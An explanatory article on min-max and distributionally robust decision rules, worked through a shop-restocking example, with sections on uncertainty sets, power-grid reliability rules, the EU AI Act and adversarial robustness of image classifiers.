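# Min-max robustness of AI decision rules against worst-case input perturbations

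## What does it mean to judge a decision rule by its worst case?

Min-max robustness is a standard for judging and designing decision rules. A decision rule is a function from what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, it might turn a demand forecast into an order quantity, or sensor readings into a generator setting. A rule for making a series of decisions over time is usually called a policy. Analysts ordinarily grade a rule by averaging its loss over the conditions it is likely to meet. Under the min-max standard, the analyst specifies a set of disturbances, finds the one in which the rule does worst, and uses the loss there as the rule's grade. The best rule is the one whose worst-case loss is lowest. The standard grew out of game theory and mathematical statistics in the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers in operations research, which applies mathematics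 to running factories, transport and supply systems, later turned it into a working method, and some now propose it for AI systems that act on their own.

A shop restocks every morning. Its software receives a forecast of the day's demand and orders that many units plus a fixed margin of b units. The designer can set only the margin, so choosing a rule means choosing b. Each unit left over at closing time costs 1, and each unit that a customer wants but cannot get costs 4. The total is the operational loss, which is the cost of an action in the world, including any penalty for breaking a limit.

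The perturbation is the gap between demand and forecast. It can come from a change in what the rule observes or in the circumstances it acts in. A software fault that lowers the forecast by 40 and a street festival that raises demand by 40 leave the shop equally short, so one number e, demand minus forecast, describes both. The adversary is whatever one imagines to be choosing e, and the mathematics doesn't require it to have intentions. It could be the weather, a faulty data feed, a shift in customers' habits, or a competitor who tampers with the forecast.

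### The two problems

Write θ for the rule, x for the circumstances, and C(θ, x) for the operational loss that the rule incurs in them. The average-case problem is

min over θ of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P₀.

Here P₀ is the nominal distribution, the designer's best estimate of how often each set of circumstances occurs, and E stands for the average under that distribution. "Min over θ" means: pick the rule for which this average is lowest. The min-max problem is

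min over θ of max over x in U of C(θ, x).

The uncertainty set U contains every set of circumstances x that the adversary may choose. In the formula, a rule's score is its highest loss over all x in U, and the chosen rule is the one with the lowest score. The formula does not use probabilities, so a disturbance in U that occurs once a century counts as much as one that occurs daily. Disturbances outside U do not count at all, so the choice of rule depends heavily on how the designer defines U.

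In the shop, θ is the margin b and x is the error e. The loss is b − e when there is a surplus and 4(e − b) when there is a shortage.

Suppose first that errors of −20, 0 and +20 occur equally often in the shop's records. As the margin b rises from 0 to 20, each extra unit adds 1 to the cost on the two days out of three when stock is left over, and saves 4 on the third, when the shop runs short. The mean cost therefore falls. Beyond 20 the shop never runs short, so each extra unit only adds cost. The best margin on average is b = 20, with a mean cost of (40 + 20 + 0) / 3 = 20.

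Ordering exactly the forecast amount would cost 33.3 on average, even though the forecast is right on average. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the mathematics of such problems by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), uses the established name "flaw of averages" for planning as if an uncertain quantity will equal its mean. The average-case problem avoids this mistake by averaging the costs instead of the inputs, but it still assumes that P₀ is correct.

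Now suppose the designer does not trust the records and assumes only that the error lies between −40 and +40. For any margin b in that range, the worst error is one of the two extremes. An error of −40 leaves b + 40 units unsold and costs b + 40. An error of +40 leaves the shop 40 − b units short and costs 160 − 4b. Raising b increases the first cost and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting b + 40 = 160 − 4b gives b = 24 and a cost of 64 at either extreme.

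| Margin b | e = −40 | e = −20 | e = 0 | e = +20 | e = +40 | Mean over −20, 0, +20 | Worst over −40 to +40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 160 | 33.3 | 160 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 24 | 64 | 44 | 24 | 4 | 64 | 24 | 64 |

Adding four units of margin lowers the worst cost from 80 to 64 but raises the mean cost from 20 to 24. In the table, the larger margin costs 4 more in every column except the last, where it saves 16, so it lowers the average cost only if errors of +40 occur on more than one day in five. A shopkeeper can choose a margin of 24 without believing that they do, because it limits the day's cost to 64 for any error between −40 and +40. The limit doesn't hold outside that range. If demand exceeds the forecast by 50, the day costs 104.

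### Who moves first

In the min-max problem, the designer commits to a rule and the adversary then responds. In the max-min problem, the adversary commits first and the designer picks the best rule for the circumstances the adversary has chosen. For the shop, the min-max value is 64 and the max-min value is 0, because a designer who knew the error e before setting the margin b would set b equal to e and incur no loss, whatever e was.

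The min-max loss is always at least as large as the max-min loss, because choosing a rule after seeing the circumstances is never worse than choosing it before. For any rule and any circumstances, the best rule for those circumstances has a loss there no greater than the given rule's, which is no greater than the given rule's worst-case loss. Every best-rule loss is therefore at most every worst-case loss, so the largest best-rule loss (max-min) is at most the smallest worst-case loss (min-max).

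The min-max order is usually the right one for a deployed rule, because the designer fixes the rule before knowing the conditions it will face, and a human attacker may have time to study it. The same order suits perturbations from sources such as weather, which don't adapt to the rule, when the designer wants a guarantee and cannot predict what will occur.

The two values coincide under certain conditions. John von Neumann proved the first such theorem in 1928, for games in which two players have finitely many moves, one player's gain is the other's loss, and both may choose their moves at random with any probabilities. Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem is much more general. Roughly, it requires that both sides choose from convex sets (sets that contain every blend of their members), that at least one of the sets is also compact, and that the loss is continuous, bowl-shaped in the designer's choice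 and dome-shaped in the adversary's. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) applies Sion's result to an adversary who picks probability distributions. When the result holds and both sides have a best choice, neither would have reason to change it after learning the other's.

The shop's loss is bowl-shaped in the margin, as the theorem requires, but it is also bowl-shaped in the error, which creates the gap of 64. The gap closes if the adversary can choose probabilities over errors instead of a single error. Suppose the error is −40 on four days in five and +40 on the fifth. Each extra unit of margin then raises the loss by 1 on four days and lowers it by 4 on the other. These cancel, so every margin from −40 to +40 has the same average loss of 64, and a designer who knew these odds in advance could do no better than one who knew only the range.

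Randomising can also help the designer, though not in the shop as it stands. The loss is bowl-shaped in b, so a margin that varies at random around 24 does no better at the extremes than a steady 24. Randomising does help if the supplier ships extra stock only in cartons of 40, so that b must be either 0 or 40. The worst cost is 160 without a carton and 80 with one, so the best fixed rule guarantees a cost of at most 80. Suppose the software instead adds the carton with probability 0.6 each morning. If the error is −40, the average cost is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. If it is +40, the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 160 = 64. Errors in between cost less on average, so the worst average cost is 64, which equals the worst cost of a steady margin of 24.

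The 64 is an average over the draw. On a morning without the carton, a surge of 40 still costs 160, twice the fixed rule's worst case. The figure also assumes that the adversary chooses the error without seeing the draw. A competitor who knows which mornings lack the carton can cause a surge of 40 on those mornings, and the randomised rule then costs 160 each time.

Retail pricing is a realistic version of the carton example. In *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, Guan and Mišić (2023) studied a firm that does not know how its customers respond to prices and wants the highest revenue under the worst of several plausible demand models. The firm randomises over several price lists. If three lists have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and there are fifty sales regions, it uses them in 10, 15 and 25 regions respectively. Guan and Mišić proved that randomising does not raise worst-case revenue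 when the allowed prices form a convex set and each possible revenue function is concave (dome-shaped) in the prices. This is the shop's situation with revenues in place of costs. Randomising can help when the firm must pick from a finite menu of prices, and on problems built from real grocery sales data it raised worst-case revenue by as much as 92%.

That figure is the top of the range, and it refers to worst-case revenue, not what a shop earns in a normal week. The advantage was smaller on held-out data, where Guan and Mišić found that the randomised prices beat the fixed robust ones under one standard form of demand curve and roughly matched them under another. *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) adds a computational argument for randomising. For choices among discrete combinations, finding the fixed choice with the best worst case can be intractable even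 approximately, while a good randomised strategy is easier to find.

### From games to robust optimization

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, extended the idea from games to decisions. Statisticians in the 1930s had one theory for estimating quantities and another for testing hypotheses. Wald's 1939 paper treated both as cases of a general problem, choosing an action from data when a wrong action causes a loss. He proposed minimising the maximum risk as one way to solve it. Risk in his sense is the expected loss under a given true distribution, plus the cost of gathering the data. Freeman (2008) notes in the encyclopedia article *Abraham Wald* that opinions differ on how much this step owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. By Wald's own account, he recognised the link with games in 1945.

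Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, compared statistical decision theory with von Neumann's theory of games. The experimenter chooses a decision function, and the other player, Nature, chooses the true distribution of the data. In one example, a buyer inspects a sample from a lot of manufactured goods and must accept or reject the whole lot without knowing what share is defective. Von Neumann's theory covered players with finitely many strategies, but statistical problems generally have infinitely many, so much of Wald's work went into extending the theory to them. Wald (1949), in a paper also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved several theorems on zero-sum games for this purpose.

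Wald acknowledged the weak point of his analogy between statistical decisions and two-person games. The experimenter wants a low risk, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. He argued that since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, it is perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature were hostile. He thought a min-max solution reasonable where no prior distribution exists or where the experimenter does not know it. This leaves open how to act with partial knowledge, which is the common case in operations.

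Wald also proved that, under weak conditions, a min-max rule is the best average-case rule for one particular distribution, which he called least favorable. People who prefer averages can therefore think of choosing by the worst case as averaging under a deliberately pessimistic forecast. In the shop, the least favorable distribution has −40 on four days in five and +40 on the fifth. No margin has a lower average cost there than 24, and its average cost of 64 equals its worst cost. Wald recommended checking for this equality to confirm a min-max solution.

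Operations researchers began with the average case. In 1955 E. M. L. Beale and George Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programming, which optimises the average outcome under explicit probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues point out that designers seldom know the distribution precisely, and that an optimiser tends to exploit errors in the estimate, so the chosen decision performs worse in practice than predicted. The average can also be very hard to compute when many quantities are uncertain. In 1973 A. L. Soyster proposed replacing the distribution with a set of possible values and optimising against the worst of them. This is robust optimization, the min-max problem given above. It received little attention until the late 1990s, when several groups revived it. Control engineers had meanwhile developed similar methods for keeping machinery stable when its physical parameters vary.

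Pure worst-case planning drew a complaint of its own: it treats every point in the set alike and can be far too cautious. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the compromise. Its adversary picks a probability distribution from an ambiguity set 𝒫, and the problem becomes

min over θ of max over P in 𝒫 of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P.

If 𝒫 contains only P₀, this is the average-case problem. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on U, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst point. This gives the plain min-max problem, and the shop returns to a margin of 24 and a cost of 64. The useful versions lie between these extremes. Herbert Scarf studied one in 1958 for the newsvendor problem, which is essentially the shop's problem. He assumed that the planner knows only the mean and variance of demand.

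Many people seem to want this kind of caution in their own choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, they prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn whose mixture they do not know, even though the second may offer equal or better odds. Kuhn and colleagues cite this aversion, and the economic theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built for it in 1989, as support for the worst-case criterion. This support is limited because it explains why a manager might be comfortable with a DRO decision but does not show whether the decision will turn out well.

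### The case for autonomous systems

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi, Wu and Xie, 2025, revised 2026) applies this tradition to AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or balance power grids. It starts from the average-case problem in the notation used above and replaces it with the DRO problem, using an ambiguity set of plausible shifts around P₀. The adversary stands for "nature, attackers, or distribution shift", where distribution shift means any change that makes operating conditions differ from those in the data. The paper holds that the more freedom a system has to act, the more explicit structure it needs, and calls this the autonomy paradox.

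In their view, average performance is a weak guide to whether such a system is safe. The speed and scale of autonomy multiply the harm from small errors and rare failures. The worst operational disasters come from unlikely, correlated conditions, such as a surge in demand while sensors degrade and suppliers fail together. Generative models add to the problem because their training rewards fidelity to typical cases and smooths away rare ones. A P₀ learned from ordinary data will therefore contain little information about the days when most of the damage occurs.

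The argument for judging a decision rule by its worst case combines two claims. The first is that the average is misleading because P₀ is wrong about rare events. A designer who accepted only this claim could estimate rare events better and go on averaging. The second is that the average is the wrong standard, because some failures are unacceptable even when they are rare enough to leave the average good. Improving P₀ would not make those failures acceptable. Dai and colleagues rely on the second claim when they write that "almost always safe" is not safe enough.

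In December 2025 a US regulator disclosed that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had recalled software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. Regulators treated this as a broken rule, and a good driving record elsewhere did not excuse it. The case shows that the public judges some failures one by one. Min-max design might not have prevented this failure, because the designers would first have had to include the stopped bus among the circumstances they tested.

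Power grid planning is a closer fit. In N-1-1 planning, engineers remove one component from a model of the grid, allow the prescribed corrective actions, remove a second component, and check that the system still meets its limits. This is worst-case reasoning over a stated list of failures, and the industry already does it routinely.

Dai and colleagues also regard randomness in an operational decision engine as a liability, because it produces inconsistent outputs and occasional violations of hard limits. This seems to conflict with the result that randomised rules can have a better worst case. The two are compatible if we distinguish deliberate randomisation, which chooses among permissible actions with known probabilities, from the sampling noise of a generative model, which may produce an impermissible one. But a designer who bans all randomness gives up some worst-case performance in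 problems like the carton example.

The article describes itself as "conceptual and design-oriented" and reports no experiments of its own. Its most detailed illustration is a factory that supplies a distribution centre under uncertain demand, delivery times and capacity. It gives the stock equations, a min-max objective that adds up production, storage and backlog costs, and a limit on the worst-case chance of running out of stock. It does not put numbers into the model or solve it, so it does not measure how a policy designed this way would compare with one designed for the average case.

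## Which disturbances should the adversary be allowed to choose?

The shop's margin of 24 depends on the assumption that the error lies between −40 and +40. Without an assumption of this kind, there is no worst case to plan for. Other assumptions fit the same sales records equally well but lead to quite different margins, some lower than the margin that is best on average.

### Where a disturbance can enter

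A disturbance can change the input a rule receives, like the shop's faulty forecast, or the circumstances themselves, like the street festival. It can also change how often certain circumstances occur. If a housing estate opens near the shop, days that used to be rare become common.

A false forecast and a real surge in demand from a festival cost the shop the same, but the distinction matters for rules that use several inputs. A rule that compares the forecast with last week's sales could catch the false forecast but not the surge. The limits on the adversary also differ, because demand cannot fall below zero or exceed what the town's population could buy, whereas a corrupted file can contain any number the software accepts.

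*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) allows changes to both the input and the outcome to be predicted. Each data point is an input-outcome pair, and a region around it contains the altered pairs. The predictor returns an interval for the outcome, and it fails at a data point if any pair in the region has an outcome outside the interval.

*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) lists common reasons why a rule meets inputs at different frequencies than under the nominal distribution. The rule may move to a new region or season, uncertainty may vary with the weather or other observed conditions, or the distribution may result from the behaviour of interacting agents. The paper's example is stock ordering. If each leftover unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 4, the best order is enough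 to meet demand on 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of days. If every day's demand rises by 10, the shop's best margin rises from 20 to 30. A shop that stays at 20 then pays 26.7 a day on average instead of 20.

### Sets of individual circumstances

The simplest uncertainty set is a box, which gives each uncertain quantity its own range around a nominal value x̄ᵢ:

U = {x : |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for every i}.

The range from −40 to +40 is a box with one dimension. Boxes with many dimensions are harsher, because the adversary may push every quantity to its limit at once. Suppose a company supplies ten such shops from one warehouse, each with an error of up to 40, and pools the stock so that only the total error matters. The box allows a total error of up to 400 in either direction. The calculation that gave the single shop a margin of 24 gives the warehouse a margin of 240 and a worst-case cost of 640.

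A norm ball limits the overall size of the disturbance: U = {x : ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ r}. If the norm is the largest single deviation, the ball is a box with equal ranges. If it is ordinary straight-line distance, the ball is round, and a large deviation in one quantity leaves less room for the others. An ellipsoid stretches the round ball to fit the data:

U = {x : (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄) ≤ γ²}.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how much the quantities vary together, and γ sets the size. Suppose each shop's error has a standard deviation of 20 and γ is 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the largest total error is 126 and the warehouse needs a margin of 76. If every pair of shops has a correlation of 0.5, the largest total error is 297 and the margin is 178. A designer who leaves out these correlations will therefore set too small a margin for events such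 as a heatwave that empties every shop on the same day.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budget set in 2004. It limits how many quantities can go wrong together:

U = {x : xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + rᵢuᵢ, |uᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i, Σ|uᵢ| ≤ Γ}.

Each uᵢ is how far a quantity moves, as a fraction of its range, and the budget Γ caps the sum of these fractions. With Γ = 3, three of the ten shops can have their worst day at once, or six can each go halfway to theirs. The total is at most 120 and the margin is 72. For quantities that cannot be negative, such as travel times, *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) studies a one-sided version of the set.

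*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010), a survey of the field, compared three such shapes on an investment problem with ten assets and 300 months of past returns. The shapes were an ellipsoid, a budget set and a "tail" set made of averages over subsets of the past months, each tested at 200 sizes. The survey also computed the exact average-case solution at eight levels of expected return. When the future matched the records, the ellipsoid and the tail set came close to the exact solution, and the budget set was often too conservative. Bertsimas and colleagues then altered every return at random by up to 2%. The exact solution now lost to at least one of the robust ones at every level, while the budget set's results hardly changed. This was a single random trial, although they call it typical. Because the budget set did worst on the original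 records but held up best when they were slightly wrong, a designer cannot choose between shapes by their performance on past data alone.

### Sets of distributions

Scarf's ambiguity set for the newsvendor problem fixes the mean and the variance:

𝒫 = {P : E[x] = μ, Var(x) = σ²}.

The errors in the shop's records are −20, 0 and +20, equally often, so their mean is 0 and their variance is 266.7. The mean and variance constrain extreme errors only loosely. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error k or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1/k², and Kuhn and colleagues give a distribution that reaches this limit. With the shop's mean and variance, that distribution has errors of −40 and +40 on one day in twelve each, although neither is in the records.

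Such an adversary makes the shop order less, as the best margin falls to 12.2. Against a margin of 20, the worst distribution has an error of about −6 on 89% of days and +46 on the rest. Large surges have to be rare to keep the variance at 266.7, so two thirds of the cost comes from unsold stock.

Divergence sets start from the nominal distribution P₀ and limit how far the adversary can change its probabilities. The best-known measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

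𝒫 = {P : Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p₀ᵢ) ≤ η}.

An adversary with this set can make recorded errors more or less frequent but cannot introduce an error that P₀ rules out. In the shop an error of +40 never occurs, so a margin above 20 is never worthwhile. The best margin is 20 up to a radius η of about 0.06, then falls until it reaches 12 at about 0.6 and stays there. Divergence sets suit a designer who trusts the list of possible events but not their frequencies.

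The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move. Its order-p version is

W_p(P, P₀) = (min E[‖x − x′‖^p])^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all plans for moving the probability of P₀, located at points x′, to form P at points x. The ambiguity set is the ball of all P with W_p(P, P₀) ≤ δ. It includes events that have never happened, as long as they are close to recorded ones or rare enough.

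For order 1, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) gives a formula that covers the shop. If the loss is the largest of several straight-line functions and nothing limits the disturbances, the worst expected loss equals the average loss under P₀ plus δ times the steepest slope. The shop's steepest slope is 4, the cost of each missing unit, so its worst expected cost is the ordinary average plus 4δ, whatever the margin b. Because every margin's cost rises by the same amount, the best margin is still 20. With δ = 5, the adversary can add 5,000 customers on one day in a thousand, and no sensible margin makes a difference against a surge that large.

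Guo tested this problem on 25,000 simulated tasks, also with costs of 1 and 4. Methods with average radii of 10 and 27 chose the same orders and had identical regret. A company could therefore adopt distributionally robust ordering and report a worst-case bound without changing its orders.

Order 2 squares the distances before averaging, which penalizes distant moves more heavily. The best margin then becomes 20 + 0.75δ, with a worst expected cost of 20 + 2δ. Fixing some moments as well as the distance can also stop the adversary from moving probability far away. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (2020) does this for stock ordering and applies the method to five years of monthly Tesla sales.

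### Moving points and shifting distributions

As the order grows, the Wasserstein distance approaches the greatest distance that any probability has to move. In a ball of infinite order, every recorded case can shift by at most δ. The adversary's best plan is then to send each case to its worst point within that distance, which gives the identity

E[max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ of C(θ, x′)] = max over W∞(P, P₀) ≤ δ of E[C(θ, x)].

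On the left, x comes from P₀ and the adversary perturbs it case by case, while on the right the adversary chooses the whole distribution P that x comes from. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states this result for classifiers and traces it to earlier proofs, including one by Matthew Staib and Stefanie Jegelka. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) also credits them. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that the left side is the usual loss in research on image classifiers, where δ keeps the change to a picture small.

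At finite orders, the adversary has one allowance for the whole distribution, so it can leave most cases alone and move a few a long way. Any case-by-case perturbation of size δ also lies inside the order-2 and order-1 balls of the same radius, so these adversaries are at least as strong as one limited to δ in each case.

The table shows the shop's best margin against each adversary.

| What the adversary may choose | Best margin | Worst cost at that margin |
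|---|---|---|
| Nothing; errors follow the records | 20 | 20 |
| Any single error from −40 to +40 | 24 | 64 |
| Any distribution with the recorded mean and variance | 12.2 | 32.7 |
| Any frequencies of −20, 0 and +20 | 12 | 32 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein ball, δ = 5, no limit on errors | 20 | 40 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein ball, δ = 5, errors within ±40 | 32 | 37 |
| Order-2 Wasserstein ball, δ = 5 | 23.75 | 30 |
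| Infinite-order Wasserstein ball, δ = 5 | 23 | 28 |

The costs in the last column come from different adversaries, so a low cost may only mean that the adversary was weak. The margins can be compared with each other, and they range from 12 to 32 for the same shop with the same records.

The two order-1 rows differ only in whether a physical limit keeps errors from exceeding +40. With the limit, the adversary does the most damage by turning days of +20 into days of +40. This raises the average cost by 4 for each unit of δ at a margin of 20, but by only 1 at a margin of 32, so the extra stock is worth buying and the cautious order is larger than it is without the limit. If errors had no upper limit, adding a lower one, such as the rule that demand cannot be negative, would change nothing, because the damage in that case comes from surges.

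Dai and colleagues write physical limits as inequalities hₖ(x) ≤ 0 that the adversary's scenarios must satisfy. In one version, each inequality only has to hold with probability at least 1 − εₖ. This fits poorly with their view that such limits are non-negotiable, because an adversary will use any allowance for impossible scenarios. If 1% of the shop's days may exceed the limit by any amount, the best margin drops from 32 back to 20. Removing impossible scenarios from the set is safer. They add that some generative models can enforce limits on every scenario they produce, which would achieve this.

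### How large should the set be?

The designer can choose an uncertainty set U that contains all but a share ε of the probability. Kuhn and colleagues note that the loss then exceeds the worst loss in U with probability at most ε. If the shop's error stays within ±40 on 99% of days, a margin of 24 keeps the cost at or below 64 on at least 99% of days.

Designers usually choose the radius of a Wasserstein ball so that the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. The worst expected loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the true expected loss with the same confidence. General theorems give a radius that achieves this, but it can be much larger than necessary when many quantities are uncertain. With m quantities (m at least 2), halving this radius takes about 2ᵐ times as much data, or roughly a thousand times as much for ten quantities.

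Guo tests a less cautious method, conformal calibration. A model learns to predict how far an estimated distribution lies from the true one. It then makes predictions for separate calibration tasks in which the true distance is known, and the analyst records how far each prediction falls short. With 99 calibration tasks and a target of 95%, the radius for a new task is the model's prediction plus the 95th smallest shortfall. The guarantee holds only if the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that it could have come anywhere in the sequence.

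On the stock-ordering tasks, the ball contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, according to a numerical approximation. Coverage ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size, so the guarantee holds on average but not for every combination. The higher coverage did not lead to better orders, as a simpler method centred on the raw data had 91% coverage and about half the regret.

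Exchangeability fails when conditions change. In a sequence of 1,500 time steps that included an abrupt shift, Guo's fixed conformal radius covered the truth only 59% of the time. A version that widened the radius after misses reached 95% coverage overall but took 123 steps to recover after the shift.

A statistical radius of this kind measures error in estimating P₀, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A designer who fears a change in conditions needs a radius that doesn't shrink, and can base one on past periods of stress. Suppose that during one holiday fortnight the shop's errors were +10, +20 and +30 equally often. Moving −20 to +10, 0 to +20 and +20 to +30 takes distances of 30, 20 and 10, which average 20, so the order-1 distance from the ordinary records is 20. A ball needs a radius of at least 20 to include that fortnight. Even that radius may be too small, because the next crisis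 may be worse than any in the records.

Dai and colleagues recommend calibrating on stress periods as part of a six-step protocol:

1. Define the limits that the system must never break, and the loss to be minimised. The shop might have a storeroom of fixed size and costs of 1 and 4.
2. Identify the plausible kinds of shift, such as festivals, faulty forecasts and late deliveries.
3. Choose the form of the ambiguity set: Wasserstein, divergence, moments or a set built around named events.
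4. Set its size from past stress periods.
5. Adjust the balance between caution and ordinary performance, and report the results for both.
6. Tie alarms during operation to breaches of the worst-case bound.

The protocol makes the choices explicit, so a manager or regulator can question them. It gives little help with the third step, though that step alone moves the shop's margin from 12 to 32. One practical check is to compute the worst distribution in a candidate set and show it to someone who knows the business. A shopkeeper would dismiss a distribution with 5,000 extra customers on one day in a thousand, which is a good reason to reject the unlimited order-1 ball.

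### Sets fixed by institutions

Power engineers take their sets of disturbances from reliability rules. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. PJM runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, and its control system simulates the loss of each bulk line and transformer during normal operation, according to a procedure quoted in PS-Wiki's *Remedial Action Scheme* (2025). The stricter N-1-1 rule, which adds a second failure, applies in planning. PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility, lists both among its studies of overloaded equipment and unacceptable voltages, and it uses the results to decide which transmission upgrades to build.

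N-1 is a budget set with Γ = 1 in which each component either works or fails. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single-failure cases, and N-1-1 gives 999,000 ordered pairs of failures. Because the list is public and the same for everyone, a utility cannot pass by picking an easier set. But N-1 treats a line through a forest the same as a line across a desert, even if one is more likely to fail. Neither rule covers a storm that brings down five lines at once.

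Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, names kinds of disturbance but does not define a set of them, such as a radius or a list of failures. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. These systems must also resist deliberate attempts to alter their behaviour, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Like the min-max formula, the article therefore covers both accidents and attacks. It would apply to a controller that serves as a safety component of an electricity supply, but not to the shop's ordering software.

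An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Events outside the set

The main objection to worst-case design is that the damage may come from an event that nobody put in the set. Enlarging the set helps only if the event is a bigger version of something already in it, and large sets produce over-cautious rules. Often the event involves a quantity that the model leaves out. The shop's model, for example, calculates the loss from only the margin and the demand error. If the delivery truck fails to arrive on a day when 300 customers come, the shop loses 1,200 at any margin, and no range for the demand error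 covers that event.

As a partial remedy, Campi and colleagues let a designer train a predictor against one region of disturbances and then bound its probability of failure for a larger region, without extra test data or knowledge of the underlying distribution. This shows how quickly protection weakens outside the training region. Someone still has to describe the larger region, and the bound assumes that the undisturbed data keep coming from the same distribution.

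Dai and colleagues reply with monitoring and fallback rules. Operators track signals such as the remaining distance to a safety limit, the rate of near misses and how often the system hits its constraints. When a signal crosses its threshold, the system is allowed fewer actions. If the breach persists, a conservative rule takes over, and if the danger continues, a human must approve each commitment. In their supply-chain example, the conservative rule is a base-stock policy, which orders enough to bring stock back up to a fixed level.

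The monitor can use the worst-case bound as an alarm, because with a margin of 24, a single day above 64 proves that a disturbance fell outside the set. An ambiguity set gives a weaker signal because it bounds only the expected cost. One day at 100 is compatible with an average of 40, so the operator may need weeks of data to tell bad luck from a change in conditions.

The reply works best where harm builds up slowly enough for someone to step in. A supply chain drifts over days or weeks, but a cascading blackout can spread within minutes, so an alarm that sounds only after a breach may come too late. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, along with the burden on human reviewers, but give no numbers for it. A monitor can also miss the fault it is meant to detect if it relies on the same corrupted feed as the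 rule, because both will then register normal conditions.

The reply also doesn't show that the fallback is safe. The conservative rule is itself a decision rule, and it takes over in circumstances the designers did not foresee. A base-stock policy is a sensible fallback when ordering becomes erratic, but if a new supermarket has taken half the shop's customers, the policy will keep restocking to the old level.

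## How does this differ from adversarial robustness in image classifiers?

In machine learning, the min-max problem is most familiar from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "horse" or "truck" to a picture. A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that a person can't tell from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this weakness as a robust optimization problem and traced their formula back to Wald. Their formula is almost the same as the shop's, but a wrong label and a bad order are different kinds of failure, and a method that prevents one may not prevent the other.

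### The classifier problem

Mądry and colleagues look for the network that solves

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P₀.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The training loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The adversary adds a perturbation δ from the set S, usually a norm ball small enough that the picture looks unchanged. The label y stays fixed because researchers assume label invariance, which means that a slightly altered picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse.

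Researchers usually measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues labels 44.04% of attacked images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record of 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with a network that labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Another network scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, but a stronger attack cut its score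 to 73.10%.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (September 2026) reported a score of 76.63% for a network that starts from random internal states. They used a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised classifiers and do not treat the result as directly comparable with leaderboard scores. The leaderboard has changed little recently. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended networks in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024.

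Replacing training loss with operational loss in the classifier formula gives the shop's earlier problem, in which every recorded error can shift by up to 5 and the best margin was 23. The methods used for classifiers also apply to this problem. An attack on a classifier follows the slope of the loss towards a worse input, and adversarial training fits the network to the inputs that such attacks find.

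*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formula averages over images, so it gives no guarantee for any particular image. Even the record-holding network misclassifies more than one in four attacked images. The shop's plain min-max problem, by contrast, limits the cost of every error in the set.

### Costs instead of labels

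Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but operational losses are rarely equal. Suppose a fault can shift the shop's forecast by 30 in either direction. Judged by the size of the error, both faults are equally bad. But if the shop keeps no margin, a forecast that is 30 too high leaves 30 units unsold and costs 30, while one that is 30 too low costs 120. An adversary who wants to hurt the shop will therefore always lower the forecast. Training the forecaster only to keep its errors small would not show its designer that low forecasts do more damage.

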